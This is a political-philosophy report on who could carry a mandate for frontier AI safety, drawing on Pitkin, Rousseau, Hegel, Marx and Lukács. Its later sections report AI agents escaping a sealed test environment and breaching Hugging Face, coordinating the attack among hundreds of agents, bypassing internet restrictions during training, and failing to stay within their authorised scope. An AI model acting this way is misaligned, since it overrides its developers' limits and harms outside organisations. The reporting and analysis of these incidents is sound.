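# Who could carry a mandate for frontier AI safety

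## What a mandate for AI safety requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Many people, including some inside those companies, now argue that this work should be done more safely or more slowly, but it is unclear who could demand this on everyone's behalf. A group would need a mandate to do so, which means a recognised right to make a demand for others, together with their continuing support. Voters give a government a mandate at an election and can take it back at the next one. Nobody has held an election about frontier AI, and most people with a stake in it live outside the countries where the leading companies work.

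### Frontier AI and the people who build it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art.

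Frontier AI can be defined by computation or by capability. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that can serve as the base for many products) whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on top of such models. An agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, for instance on a computer network. A statute probably needs a number. But for a political question capability is the better guide, because the number becomes outdated as training methods improve, and the same model can do more harm once someone gives it tools and permissions.

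The best-known builders of frontier AI are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all American companies or parts of one. Chinese firms such as Moonshot are not far behind. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's news report *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A rule that bound only this year's leaders could therefore miss a good part of the danger by next year.

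The matter became pressing in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to help build the means of slowing development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI delayed some training in September, and in November Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The underlying fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The harm so far has been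 small, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges of the Hugging Face breach, but he worries about the same behaviour in a more capable system. Although he has commercial reasons not to make such a forecast, Amodei (2026) guessed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

### Three demands and what they cost

A safety demand is a demand for measures that bind developers, who already make many voluntary promises. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary. Anthropic's delay is also voluntary, and the people who ordered it can end it. The three demands used as examples throughout are outside evaluation before release, an enforceable duty to stop when safeguards are lacking, and an international agreement to slow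 development.

Proposals for outside evaluation vary in strength. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. By November, Amodei wanted government agencies or licensed organisations to test the models, and a regulator to have the power to ban the release of one that proved too dangerous, according to the summary of his proposals in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Testing takes time, and delays are expensive for developers. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported from the company's prospectus. If a rival releases something better while the evaluators are still at work, the model under test will be behind when it reaches the market. A ban would cost far more, since the developer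 would have paid for the training and could not sell the model.

The idea of a duty to stop predates the events of 2026. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer pause certain research and development each time a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause too when they hear of the finding. A duty to stop is enforceable when someone other than the developer can decide that the condition for stopping has been met and can make the developer stop.

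Anthropic could probably afford to stop training for some weeks, but it might not be able to afford a year's stop while rivals kept working. Its revenue rises and falls with use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the prospectus. The company expects to owe a single supplier, SpaceX's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than its average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026, which was about $2.7 billion, or $16.3 billion in total. This comparison somewhat overstates the hardship, because revenue was growing fast and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, or about $5.6 billion a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus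 by the blogger thezvi, counts $131 billion on hand. A company that stops training can also keep selling its existing models and use idle chips to serve customers.

An international agreement would change who bears the loss from slowing down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. An agreement with verification removes the reason to press on, because a developer that slows down no longer loses its lead to one that doesn't. Each company would still bear the absolute loss from slower development, which may be the largest loss of all. On thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI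 systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. An agreement to slow development would presumably restrict that work, and the company has already committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers.

### Speaking for people who did not choose you

Anthropic's founding mission, to build AI for the "benefit of humanity", is an example of a claim to act for others. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions that phrase alongside the company's own warning of existential risks. Humanity did not choose Anthropic for the job, but whether a mandate requires such a choice is an open question.

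The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin gives reason to think it doesn't, or not by itself. Representation, in Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), is several things that share a name, and people who quarrel over whether someone is a true representative are often using different senses of the word. The entry *Political Representation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out her distinctions. Authorisation concerns how a representative comes by the position, for instance through an election. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. Neither tells us whether the representative does the job well. Resemblance is a matter of sharing the interests or experiences of the represented, and acting for others is a matter of what the representative does and whether it serves them. (Pitkin also describes symbolic representation,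 in which someone stands for a people much as a monarch does, and which lasts as long as the people accept it.)

Anthropic has authorisation only from its own founders, investors and staff. Its accountability is uneven. A customer can leave, a shareholder can sell and a legislature can pass a law, but a farmer in Malawi who has never bought the product has no way to hold the company to account. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to guard its mission. As a company of highly paid engineers in San Francisco, Anthropic also does not closely resemble humanity as a whole.

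Anthropic's best case for a mandate is that it acts for others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Even if this claim, which is the company's own, is true, acting for others is not enough to represent them. According to another article titled *Political Representation*, in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, to represent people in this sense is to act in their interest and respond to their wishes, so the representative is never simply an independent expert. A company that decides for itself what is good for humanity, and then does it, is an independent expert, though perhaps a benevolent one.

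Unelected bodies can represent people, as social movements and international organisations often do. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld holds that a person counts as a representative once the relevant audience accepts them as one. By that standard, a chief executive could become humanity's representative on AI safety simply because governments treated him as one. Rehfeld's account defines representation, and it allows for undemocratic cases. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that representatives who create their own constituency escape both the authorisation that elections give beforehand and the accountability they impose afterwards. An unelected group that wants a mandate therefore needs a substitute for both.

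### The general interest

An older view avoids the problem of consent by treating interests as objective, so that one can serve an interest without asking the people who have it. Pitkin finds this view in Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, for whom interest had an impersonal reality “unattached” to particular persons. People who say that safety is plainly in everyone's interest rely on a similar idea. They appeal to a general interest, meaning what the members of a society, or all people, have reason to want in common, rather than what one group wants for itself.

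Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew the classic contrast between the will of all and the general will in *The Social Contract* (1762), in a chapter reprinted by SparkNotes as *Book II, Chapter III*. The will of all is the sum of private wills, each aimed at its own advantage, while the general will concerns only the common interest. Rousseau proposes finding the general will by taking away from the private wills “the pluses and minuses that cancel one another” and keeping what remains.

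Two developers might each want to release their own model immediately while the other waits for outside evaluation. These wishes cancel out, but the developers also share a wish not to live among AI systems that nobody can stop. A rule that binds them both would serve that shared wish, though neither might ever ask for such a rule on its own.

Rousseau also gave an account of why people act against an interest they share. A man who separates his own interest from the common one sees that the public harm will hurt him too, but his share of it "seems to him negligible" beside his private gain (Book IV, Standard Ebooks edition). Let *g* be what a developer gains by releasing a model early, *D* the expected damage to everyone, and *s* the fraction of that damage that falls on the developer's own people. Self-interest favours release whenever *g* > *sD*, but society as a whole loses whenever *D*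 > *g*. When *s* is small, both conditions hold over a wide range of cases, *sD* < *g* < *D*.

If the damage includes everyone's death, *D* is so large that even a tiny share of it could outweigh the gain, and even a selfish developer ought to stop. But *D* should count only the damage that this developer's release adds. If rivals will build the same system anyway, one company's restraint may prevent very little, and developers again face the prisoner's dilemma.

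Rousseau's warning about factions applies to anyone who offers to speak for everyone. When people form an association, its will is general in relation to its members but particular in relation to the state. Even if all the members of a company, profession or trade union agree, their shared will is still one private will among others. A national government is in the same position relative to the rest of the world.

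One objection is that no such common interest exists, or at least none definite enough to act on. People disagree about how fast AI should develop, often for good reasons. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone with such a disease today may reasonably accept a greater risk from AI in return for an earlier cure, while a healthy person of thirty may not. It isn't obvious that subtracting their differences leaves anything except a vague wish that things go well. If we say that their real interests agree even though their wishes differ, we need a way to identify those interests, because without one anyone can present a private will as the general one. Pitkin relied on objective interests in judging representatives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry faults her for never adequately explaining how to identify them.

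The objection has more force against some demands than others. The patient and the healthy person might both accept outside evaluation but disagree about an agreement to slow everything down. So it makes sense to expect anyone who claims a general interest in safety to establish it for each demand.

### Four tests

The candidates for a mandate differ widely, so this report compares them using the same four working tests, described below. The tests draw on Pitkin and Rousseau, but neither proposed them as a set.

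*Breadth* is how far a group's interest coincides with the general interest in safety. A group's interest here means what it stands to gain or lose, regardless of what its members say they care about. A group whose interest coincided completely with the general one would be close to what Hegel and Marx called a universal class.

*Authorisation* is whether the people being represented have agreed to it and can withdraw their agreement. This combines Pitkin's authorisation and accountability, because consent means little if nobody can withdraw it. Resemblance is not a separate test because it matters mainly as evidence of breadth, and people who look alike can want opposite things.

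*Leverage* is the ability to penalize those who refuse the demand. The penalty has to be comparable to what they would lose by complying, since a developer that stands to lose billions of dollars by stopping will put up with a lot of bad publicity.

*Endurance* is the ability to keep making the demand after attention fades or the group's circumstances change. A company may sell shares to the public, a government may lose an election, and a frightening incident may drop out of the news.

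Each of these requirements is a matter of degree, and a group can do very well on one and badly on another. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes advanced chips on which Anthropic depends, according to NDTV Profit's report on the prospectus. It could do enormous damage to developers that rejected outside evaluation by refusing to supply them, a kind of leverage that few governments have. Yet the company makes its money from the chips, and no public has asked it to decide how AI should develop, so it does poorly on breadth and fails on authorisation. A petition for the same demand, signed by a billion people who could each remove their name, would do far better on both. But a developer could ignore it without consequence unless the signatories were also prepared to act, for example by voting on the issue or boycotting the product, and to keep doing so for years.

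## The universal class in Hegel and Marx

Most groups put their own interest ahead of the public's when the two conflict. Hegel and Marx each thought he had found an exception, a group whose position in society would lead it to serve the interest of the whole. Hegel called this group the universal class and identified it with the civil service. Marx thought civil servants looked after themselves like everyone else, and he gave the role to industrial workers.

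### Hegel's civil servants

Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) divides society into three classes by how people make a living. Farmers live off the land, and the business class, from craftsmen to merchants, lives by making and trading goods. People in both classes work for their own benefit. Through the market their work also supplies everyone else, but their private interests still collide, and Hegel compares civil society, the sphere of work and trade, to a battlefield. The third class, the civil servants, therefore has to apply the law and look after the interests people share.

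An official who has to find his own living has a reason to neglect his duties or take bribes. A customs officer who depends on payments from merchants, for example, is unlikely to inspect their cargo closely. Hegel therefore wanted officials either to have private means or to draw an allowance from the state, so that "private interest finds its satisfaction in its work for the universal".

Hegel did not think pay was enough by itself. He argued that a knight errant who dispenses justice as he travels is unreliable because he can stop whenever he likes, but that an official who clings to his post merely for the money has no real right to it either. Officials have to give up their selfish aims and find satisfaction in doing their duty, and they keep the post only as long as they perform it.

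Hegel also wanted checks, starting with how officials are chosen. Nobody may buy or inherit an office. Any citizen may apply, but candidates have to prove their ability. Since nobody can rank the qualified candidates exactly, the crown chooses among them.

Once in office, officials answer to their superiors. Hegel admitted that this control is incomplete, because officials deal with the public directly, and because they can form a clique against the people above and below them. Sometimes the sovereign has to step in, as Frederick the Great did when he took the side of a miller named Arnold against the courts. (It is an awkward example, since Frederick jailed judges who had probably applied the law correctly.)

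Hegel thought control also had to come from below, through Corporations, the self-governing bodies of trades, professions and towns. He did not think highly of the people who ran them, who in his view knew their own trade but often missed how it affected everything else. He valued the Corporations because they had their own authority, which would obstruct an overbearing official. Without them, he thought, most of the population was only a heap of separate individuals, and he complained that recent governments had concentrated on control from above and left the lower classes more or less unorganised.

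Finally, he relied on education and on the size of a modern state. An official who handles the affairs of millions deals with fewer relatives and personal enemies, and gets into the habit of taking a general view. Hegel knew that an educated class could abuse its position without such checks, as lawyers had done when they obscured the law with pedantry and a foreign language and turned justice into a source of profit.

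The scheme is more careful than the name "universal class" suggests, but it does poorly on authorisation. A hereditary monarch appoints the officials, so the people whose interests they look after have no part in choosing them. *Hegel's Political Philosophy* (*Critical Review*, 2021) describes the scheme as bureaucratic paternalism. On this reading, officials learn from Hegel's philosophy to tell what people need from what they happen to want, which leaves officials little reason to ask people what they want.

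### Marx's reply

In *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, written in 1843, Karl Marx copied out Hegel's paragraphs on the executive and attacked them one by one. He agreed that a salaried post joins the official's private interest to the state's, but thought that the private interest wins. For the individual official, the purpose of the state becomes "a pursuit of higher posts, the building of a career", and the state's interest becomes one more private aim competing with the others.

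The same thing happens to whole departments, as the aims of the state turn into the aims of bureaus. If a school inspector's superiors never visit the schools and judge him by the number of reports he files, he will file a great many, even though his job is to improve the schools. Marx added that the members of a hierarchy mislead one another about what they know. Those at the top trust their juniors to understand the particulars, while the juniors trust them to understand the general interest. Outsiders can't easily correct the resulting mistakes, because officials regard publicity as a betrayal.

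Marx had an answer to each of Hegel's checks on officials. Hegel had noted that any citizen can become an official. Marx replied that any Catholic can become a priest, yet the clergy still stands over the laity. He wanted a universal class to which every citizen already belonged. Hegel expected the hierarchy to restrain officials, but it seemed to Marx the main abuse, because it punishes an official who offends against it and protects him when he does wrong on its behalf. Marx thought the Corporations offered only a permanent fight with the bureaucracy. He expected an official's education to lose out to his mechanical daily work, which is also his livelihood. He also doubted that the size of the state would restrain officials, since Russia was very large and its officials were still arbitrary.

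Some of Marx's criticism is unfair. A permanent fight with independent associations may be the best protection against officials available, and several imperfect checks can together do what none would do alone. Marx also gave almost no evidence about how actual civil services behaved. But his central objection is hard to answer by adding checks, and it applies to anyone who makes a living from looking after the general interest, because a salary removes financial need but not ambition.

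Marx concluded that the bureaucracy would disappear only when some particular interest really became the general one. He had not yet named anyone with such an interest.

### A class with radical chains

In his introduction to *A Contribution to the Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, published in February 1844, Marx asked how Germany could have a revolution when its politics lagged so far behind those of France. His answer was the proletariat, the class of propertyless workers.

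Marx started from how revolutions usually go. One class, acting from its own situation, sets out to free society as a whole and ends up ruling it. It frees everyone only if everyone shares its situation, for example by having money and education or being able to get them at will. His model was the French bourgeoisie of 1789. The right to enter any profession was much more useful to a lawyer's son than to a day labourer who could not read.

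Such a class still has to persuade other people to follow it, and Marx thought energy and self-confidence would not be enough. It must arouse a moment of enthusiasm in which the rest of society recognises the class as its general representative. This is close to Rehfeld's view that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts, but Marx also required that, in that moment, the claims of the class truly be the claims of society.

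Marx also thought the liberating class needs an opponent. People see one class as their liberator when they can blame another for everything that is wrong, so that removing it looks like freedom for all. In France, the nobility and clergy filled this role, and the bourgeoisie, which stood nearest to them and opposed them, came to be seen as the liberator. This implies, though Marx did not say so, that the liberating class can lose its standing by winning, because the opponent that united everyone behind it is gone.

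Marx saw no class in Germany that could repeat what had happened in France. Each was already fighting the class below before it had beaten the class above. The bourgeoisie was still fighting the monarchy, the nobility and the bureaucrats when the workers began to turn against it, and it hardly dared to think of emancipation. Marx therefore looked for a class that would have no choice but to pursue it. His argument that the proletariat was such a class runs roughly as follows.

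1. A class that suffers a particular wrong can obtain a particular right, and the rest of society can stay as it is. Merchants whom the law bars from public office, for example, need only a change in that law.
2. The proletariat suffers "no particular wrong, but wrong generally". It has no property and no old privileges to restore, and it can appeal only to the fact that its members are human beings.
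3. No particular right will therefore free it. It has to overturn the premises of the existing order, including private property.
4. The other classes exist only on those premises, so overturning them dissolves every class and frees the people in it.
5. The proletariat therefore cannot free itself without freeing everyone.

Members of what Marx called a class with "radical chains" need no special virtue to serve the general interest, because they can escape their own misery only in a way that also serves everyone else.

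Later events undermined the claim that no particular right could help the workers. In the following century, workers in many countries won the vote, shorter hours and pensions, while private property remained. A defender of Marx can rightly say that this was relief and that a comfortable employee still works for an owner. But such an employee also has something to lose, and may reasonably prefer another pay rise to a revolution. Marx ignored this possibility because he thought gradual liberation could work in France but was impossible in Germany.

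It is also doubtful that the revolution would free everyone, since factory owners would lose their factories. Marx would have replied that private property deforms the owner's life too, but few owners have wanted to give it up. For Marx, people have a general interest whether they know it or not, which raises the same question as Burke's version does about who gets to say what that interest is.

Finally, Marx argues that the proletariat has a reason to change society but does not show that it can. He wrote that the class was only beginning to appear in Germany. He expected its understanding to come from philosophy, which he called the head of the emancipation, with the proletariat as its heart. He did not discuss what would happen if the proletariat disagreed with the philosophers.

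### What workers think and what they would think

The disagreement was plain by 1920, when many European workers preferred reform to revolution. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1920) tried to explain how a class could have a revolutionary consciousness that most of its members lacked. He later included this essay, *Class Consciousness*, in his book *History and Class Consciousness*.

Lukács distinguished what workers actually think from the consciousness one can impute to their position. (The historian Stedman Jones, in *The Marxism of the Early Lukacs*, prefers the translation "ascribed".) Imputed consciousness is what people in a given position would think and feel if they could fully assess their situation and the resulting interests. It is "neither the sum nor the average" of what class members think. Rousseau had similarly said that counting private wills need not reveal the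 general will.

Suppose a miners' union drops its demand to own the mine in return for higher wages, and nearly all the miners vote for the deal. In Lukács's view, the vote does not settle whether the deal serves their class. The wage rise might be a step towards the final goal of abolishing class society, or it might hide that goal from them. He called it "opportunism" to mistake workers' present state of mind for their class consciousness. He also quoted Marx's warning to trade unions that they were fighting the effects of the system and leaving its causes alone.

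Earlier classes did not have this problem, because they could change society without understanding what they were doing. A merchant who wanted freer trade helped to bring down feudalism whether he meant to or not. But the workers' victory would abolish their own class along with the others, and Lukács thought they could achieve this only consciously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lukács, he considered them capable of it because of how they experience society. Workers and owners both experience it as something alien that runs by its own laws. But the worker also appears to himself as one of the objects in it, although he knows that he is a person who acts, and this contradiction makes it hard for him to take appearances at face value. Workers can therefore come to understand society, though there is no guarantee that they will.

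If most workers have not yet reached this understanding, someone else has to hold it for them. In *History and Class Consciousness*, Lukács (1923) gave that role to the Communist Party, which he described as the form the workers' class consciousness takes. The workers might ignore the party's slogans for a time, but he was confident that history would prove the party right.

The danger is that nothing the workers do can then count against the party. The party can treat their support as proof that it understands their interest, and their refusal as proof that they do not yet understand it themselves, so nobody can withdraw a mandate of this kind.

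Lukács did hold that the party's strength is moral and that it can lead only after it has fought for and earned the trust of the masses. But he added that the masses might see only obscurely that the party carried out their will. Feenberg, in *Post-Utopian Marxism*, rejects the common picture of Lukács as an early Stalinist. According to the Stanford entry, he never settled on one view of the party, leaning at times towards the workers' own spontaneous action and at times towards an elite. In later life he stressed that these writings were experimental, and he came to think that it would take a miracle for this imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary practice.

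Imputing an interest to people is harmless in many everyday cases. If a village well is poisoned and the villagers don't know it, a doctor can correctly say they have an interest in closing it. But she can also show them the test results, and expects them to agree once they have seen them. If they look carefully and still disagree, she should consider whether she has misjudged the water or what they care about. Lukács's party had no comparable test short of the revolution itself.

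### How the features came apart

Lukács never doubted that workers were the right class, and in *Lenin* (1924) he based their leading role among all the oppressed on their position in production. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen listed four features that had made the working class seem special to socialists. They had believed that its members were the majority of society, produced society's wealth, were exploited, and were in need.

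Two more features were supposed to follow. Because workers were in such need, they had nothing to lose from a revolution. And because they were also the majority and the producers, they had the power as well as the will to change society, and so they would change it. Cohen found all of these features in the American union song "Solidarity Forever", in which the people who built the cities stand starving outside them.

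If one group has all these features, a socialist hardly needs a theory of justice, because the people with the strongest moral claim also have the most to gain and the means to get it. Cohen argued that no group in the advanced capitalist countries still has all the features, if any ever did.

A car worker in Detroit in the 1960s might have had a union wage, a house and a pension. He produced wealth, and on Marx's account his employer exploited him by keeping part of it, but he was not in desperate need and had a good deal to lose. Someone too ill to work is in need, but she performs no labour for an employer to exploit and cannot go on strike. A garment worker in Dhaka is productive, exploited and poor, but many of the people who wear the clothes she sews live in countries where she has no vote.

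A broader definition of the working class doesn't solve the problem. If the class includes everyone who works for a wage, it is a majority again, but it also includes surgeons and bank managers. Manual workers in industry have more in common, but in rich countries they are a small minority.

The separation also creates conflicts within what was once a single cause. A tax on the car worker's wages might pay for the sick woman's care. Someone who believes workers have a right to what they produce has a reason to oppose the tax, while someone who believes resources should go to those in need will support it. Socialists could hold both beliefs comfortably as long as they thought the producers and the needy were the same people. Cohen concluded that egalitarians now have to argue for equality on moral grounds, because they can't rely on history to bring it about.

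André Gorz, an Austrian-born French writer on the left, had already given up on the proletariat in *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980). He argued that Marx had derived its mission from philosophy rather than from observing workers. He also doubted that workers could take over modern industry and run it for themselves. Production is spread over so many plants and countries that workers at one plant may make a single component of a product they never see whole, so seizing the plant would give them very little control.

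Gorz replaced the working class with a "non-class of non-workers", made up of the unemployed and of people in temporary or part-time jobs they don't identify with. He expected automation to enlarge it. Its members want freedom from work more than power over it, and Gorz was careful not to assign them a historical mission. They would have had trouble carrying one out, because people who move between jobs have no common workplace where they can organise, and an employer who can easily replace them loses little when they stop working.

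Other writers proposed different successors. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, for example, called intellectuals and technical experts a "flawed universal class". Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe denied that any class had a privileged role. The Marxist historian Ellen Meiksins Wood answered several of these critics in *The Retreat from Class* (1986). She argued that workers still have the most direct interest in ending exploitation, because they suffer it, and that they still occupy the place in the economy from which people can stop it. In her view, workers' failure to make a revolution doesn't show that anyone else could, and critics who abandon them must explain who has both the reason and the power to take their place.

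Wood was right that many of the proposed successors lack power. A rail strike can halt a city within hours, while a gathering of the underemployed can't easily do so. But her challenge to name a better candidate is weaker than it looks, because there may be no group with both the reason and the power to act. Her argument is also specific to socialism, because workers' direct interest in ending exploitation gives them no special interest in other things that would benefit everyone, such as clean air or peace.

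### What a universal group would need

None of these theories identified a group that anyone could safely trust with the general interest, but they provide a checklist for judging other proposed groups.

- Its members have an interest in the general demand because of their position, whatever their opinions or their character.
- Nobody can satisfy them, or their leaders, with a private concession that leaves the general problem in place.
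- They can get what they want without merely replacing the people they oppose and leaving everyone else as before.
- Other people depend on something that they can withhold, and cannot quickly find a substitute.
- They can recognise one another as a group and adopt the aim as their own once they have heard the case for it. If they hear the case and reject it, their spokesmen accept the answer.
- People outside the group accept it as speaking for them, and can stop doing so. A visible opponent makes this acceptance easier to win and perhaps harder to keep.
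- The group's interest survives success, including the salaries, offices and careers that come with an organisation of its own.

The list makes the earlier tests more demanding. Breadth, for instance, requires that a group's interest still match the general interest after someone offers the group a better deal for itself. Cohen's analysis also requires the same people to have all the features at once. If the strongest interest and the power belong to different people, they can still form an alliance, but they will have to bargain over its terms, and either side may leave for a better offer.

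## The case for AI developers

AI developers can stop their own training runs faster than anyone else can. A government would first need a law or an order, and workers or voters would have to organise. Developers also know their own systems better than outsiders do, and several of their chief executives now say publicly that the industry should slow down. If the rest of the world could rely on developers to slow down, it might not need to demand that they do.

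### What developers say for themselves

Amodei set out the fullest version of the case in September. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and break into computers, and they had begun to speed up work on their successors. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

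Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would, with their governments' help, agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Those governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would then build the most powerful systems first.

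Developers can also act quickly, since a company can reassign its engineers in the time a legislature takes to schedule a hearing. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

Amodei also believes that one careful company can improve the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that this approach works best when the careful company is in the lead, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

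Finally, developers would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of his own smoke, they could not move away from the harm caused by an AI system that nobody can stop.

This gives developers a real interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, but it is a weaker safeguard than one might expect, because people choose whether to become AI developers. Someone who thinks the work will probably kill everyone usually does something else, so the people who end up in charge are the ones who found the risk acceptable. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be made safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. Rousseau's problem still applies to smaller harms, because those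 fall mostly on other people.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 is a hard test of the claim that developers see dangers first. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. An August investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

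Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, by its own account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic was slower still, disclosing at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

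But only OpenAI had the records that could explain what the agents had been doing, and METR could study them only because OpenAI let it. Developers have the means to see a danger first, but they don't necessarily look for it.

The breach is also relevant to how other company heads responded to Amodei's essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the day it appeared and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

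Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, thought each company should simply not release a product it wasn't confident in (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

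Huang's rule suits most products. A carmaker that sells unsafe brakes loses customers and lawsuits, so carmakers have good reason to test their brakes. But OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had not bought them. Holding back a release does not prevent a system from causing harm while its developer is still testing it.

### Missions and who can enforce them

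Anthropic's prospectus mentions the company's mission, which it calls the "Company Purpose", 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further in one respect, promising that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and help the rival.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public good. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* illustrates the difference this makes with Musk's purchase of Twitter. According to the law professor Stavros Gadinis, Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to accept, even if they thought he would run the company badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation might have been able to refuse.

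This protects directors who want to do the right thing, but it doesn't compel anyone to do it. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors for failing to strike the balance, but it gives no such right to the people who are supposed to benefit. If Anthropic put profit ahead of humanity's interests, only shareholders, who would have gained from that decision, could sue over its purpose.

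On his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as giving the founders a special class of share that lets them run the company more or less indefinitely. Once enough of them leave, the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over. This arrangement might well protect a costly safety decision from impatient investors, but it would protect a reckless decision equally well, because the founders stay in control whatever they decide.

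### What developers have given up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could drop the pledge just by revising its own policy, because nobody outside the company could have enforced it.

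A reasonable defence of the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful may build the most powerful system. But the new version allows Anthropic to keep going in the situation the old pledge seemed designed for, a close race in which stopping would put it at a disadvantage.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepared its latest models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another agent bypassed internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company set no date for resuming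 and said it would wait until it was confident in new safeguards.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up sales of a new flagship indefinitely, though no regulator required it to. This is good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a large loss. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because a bank would be unlikely to buy an agent that might exceed its instructions.

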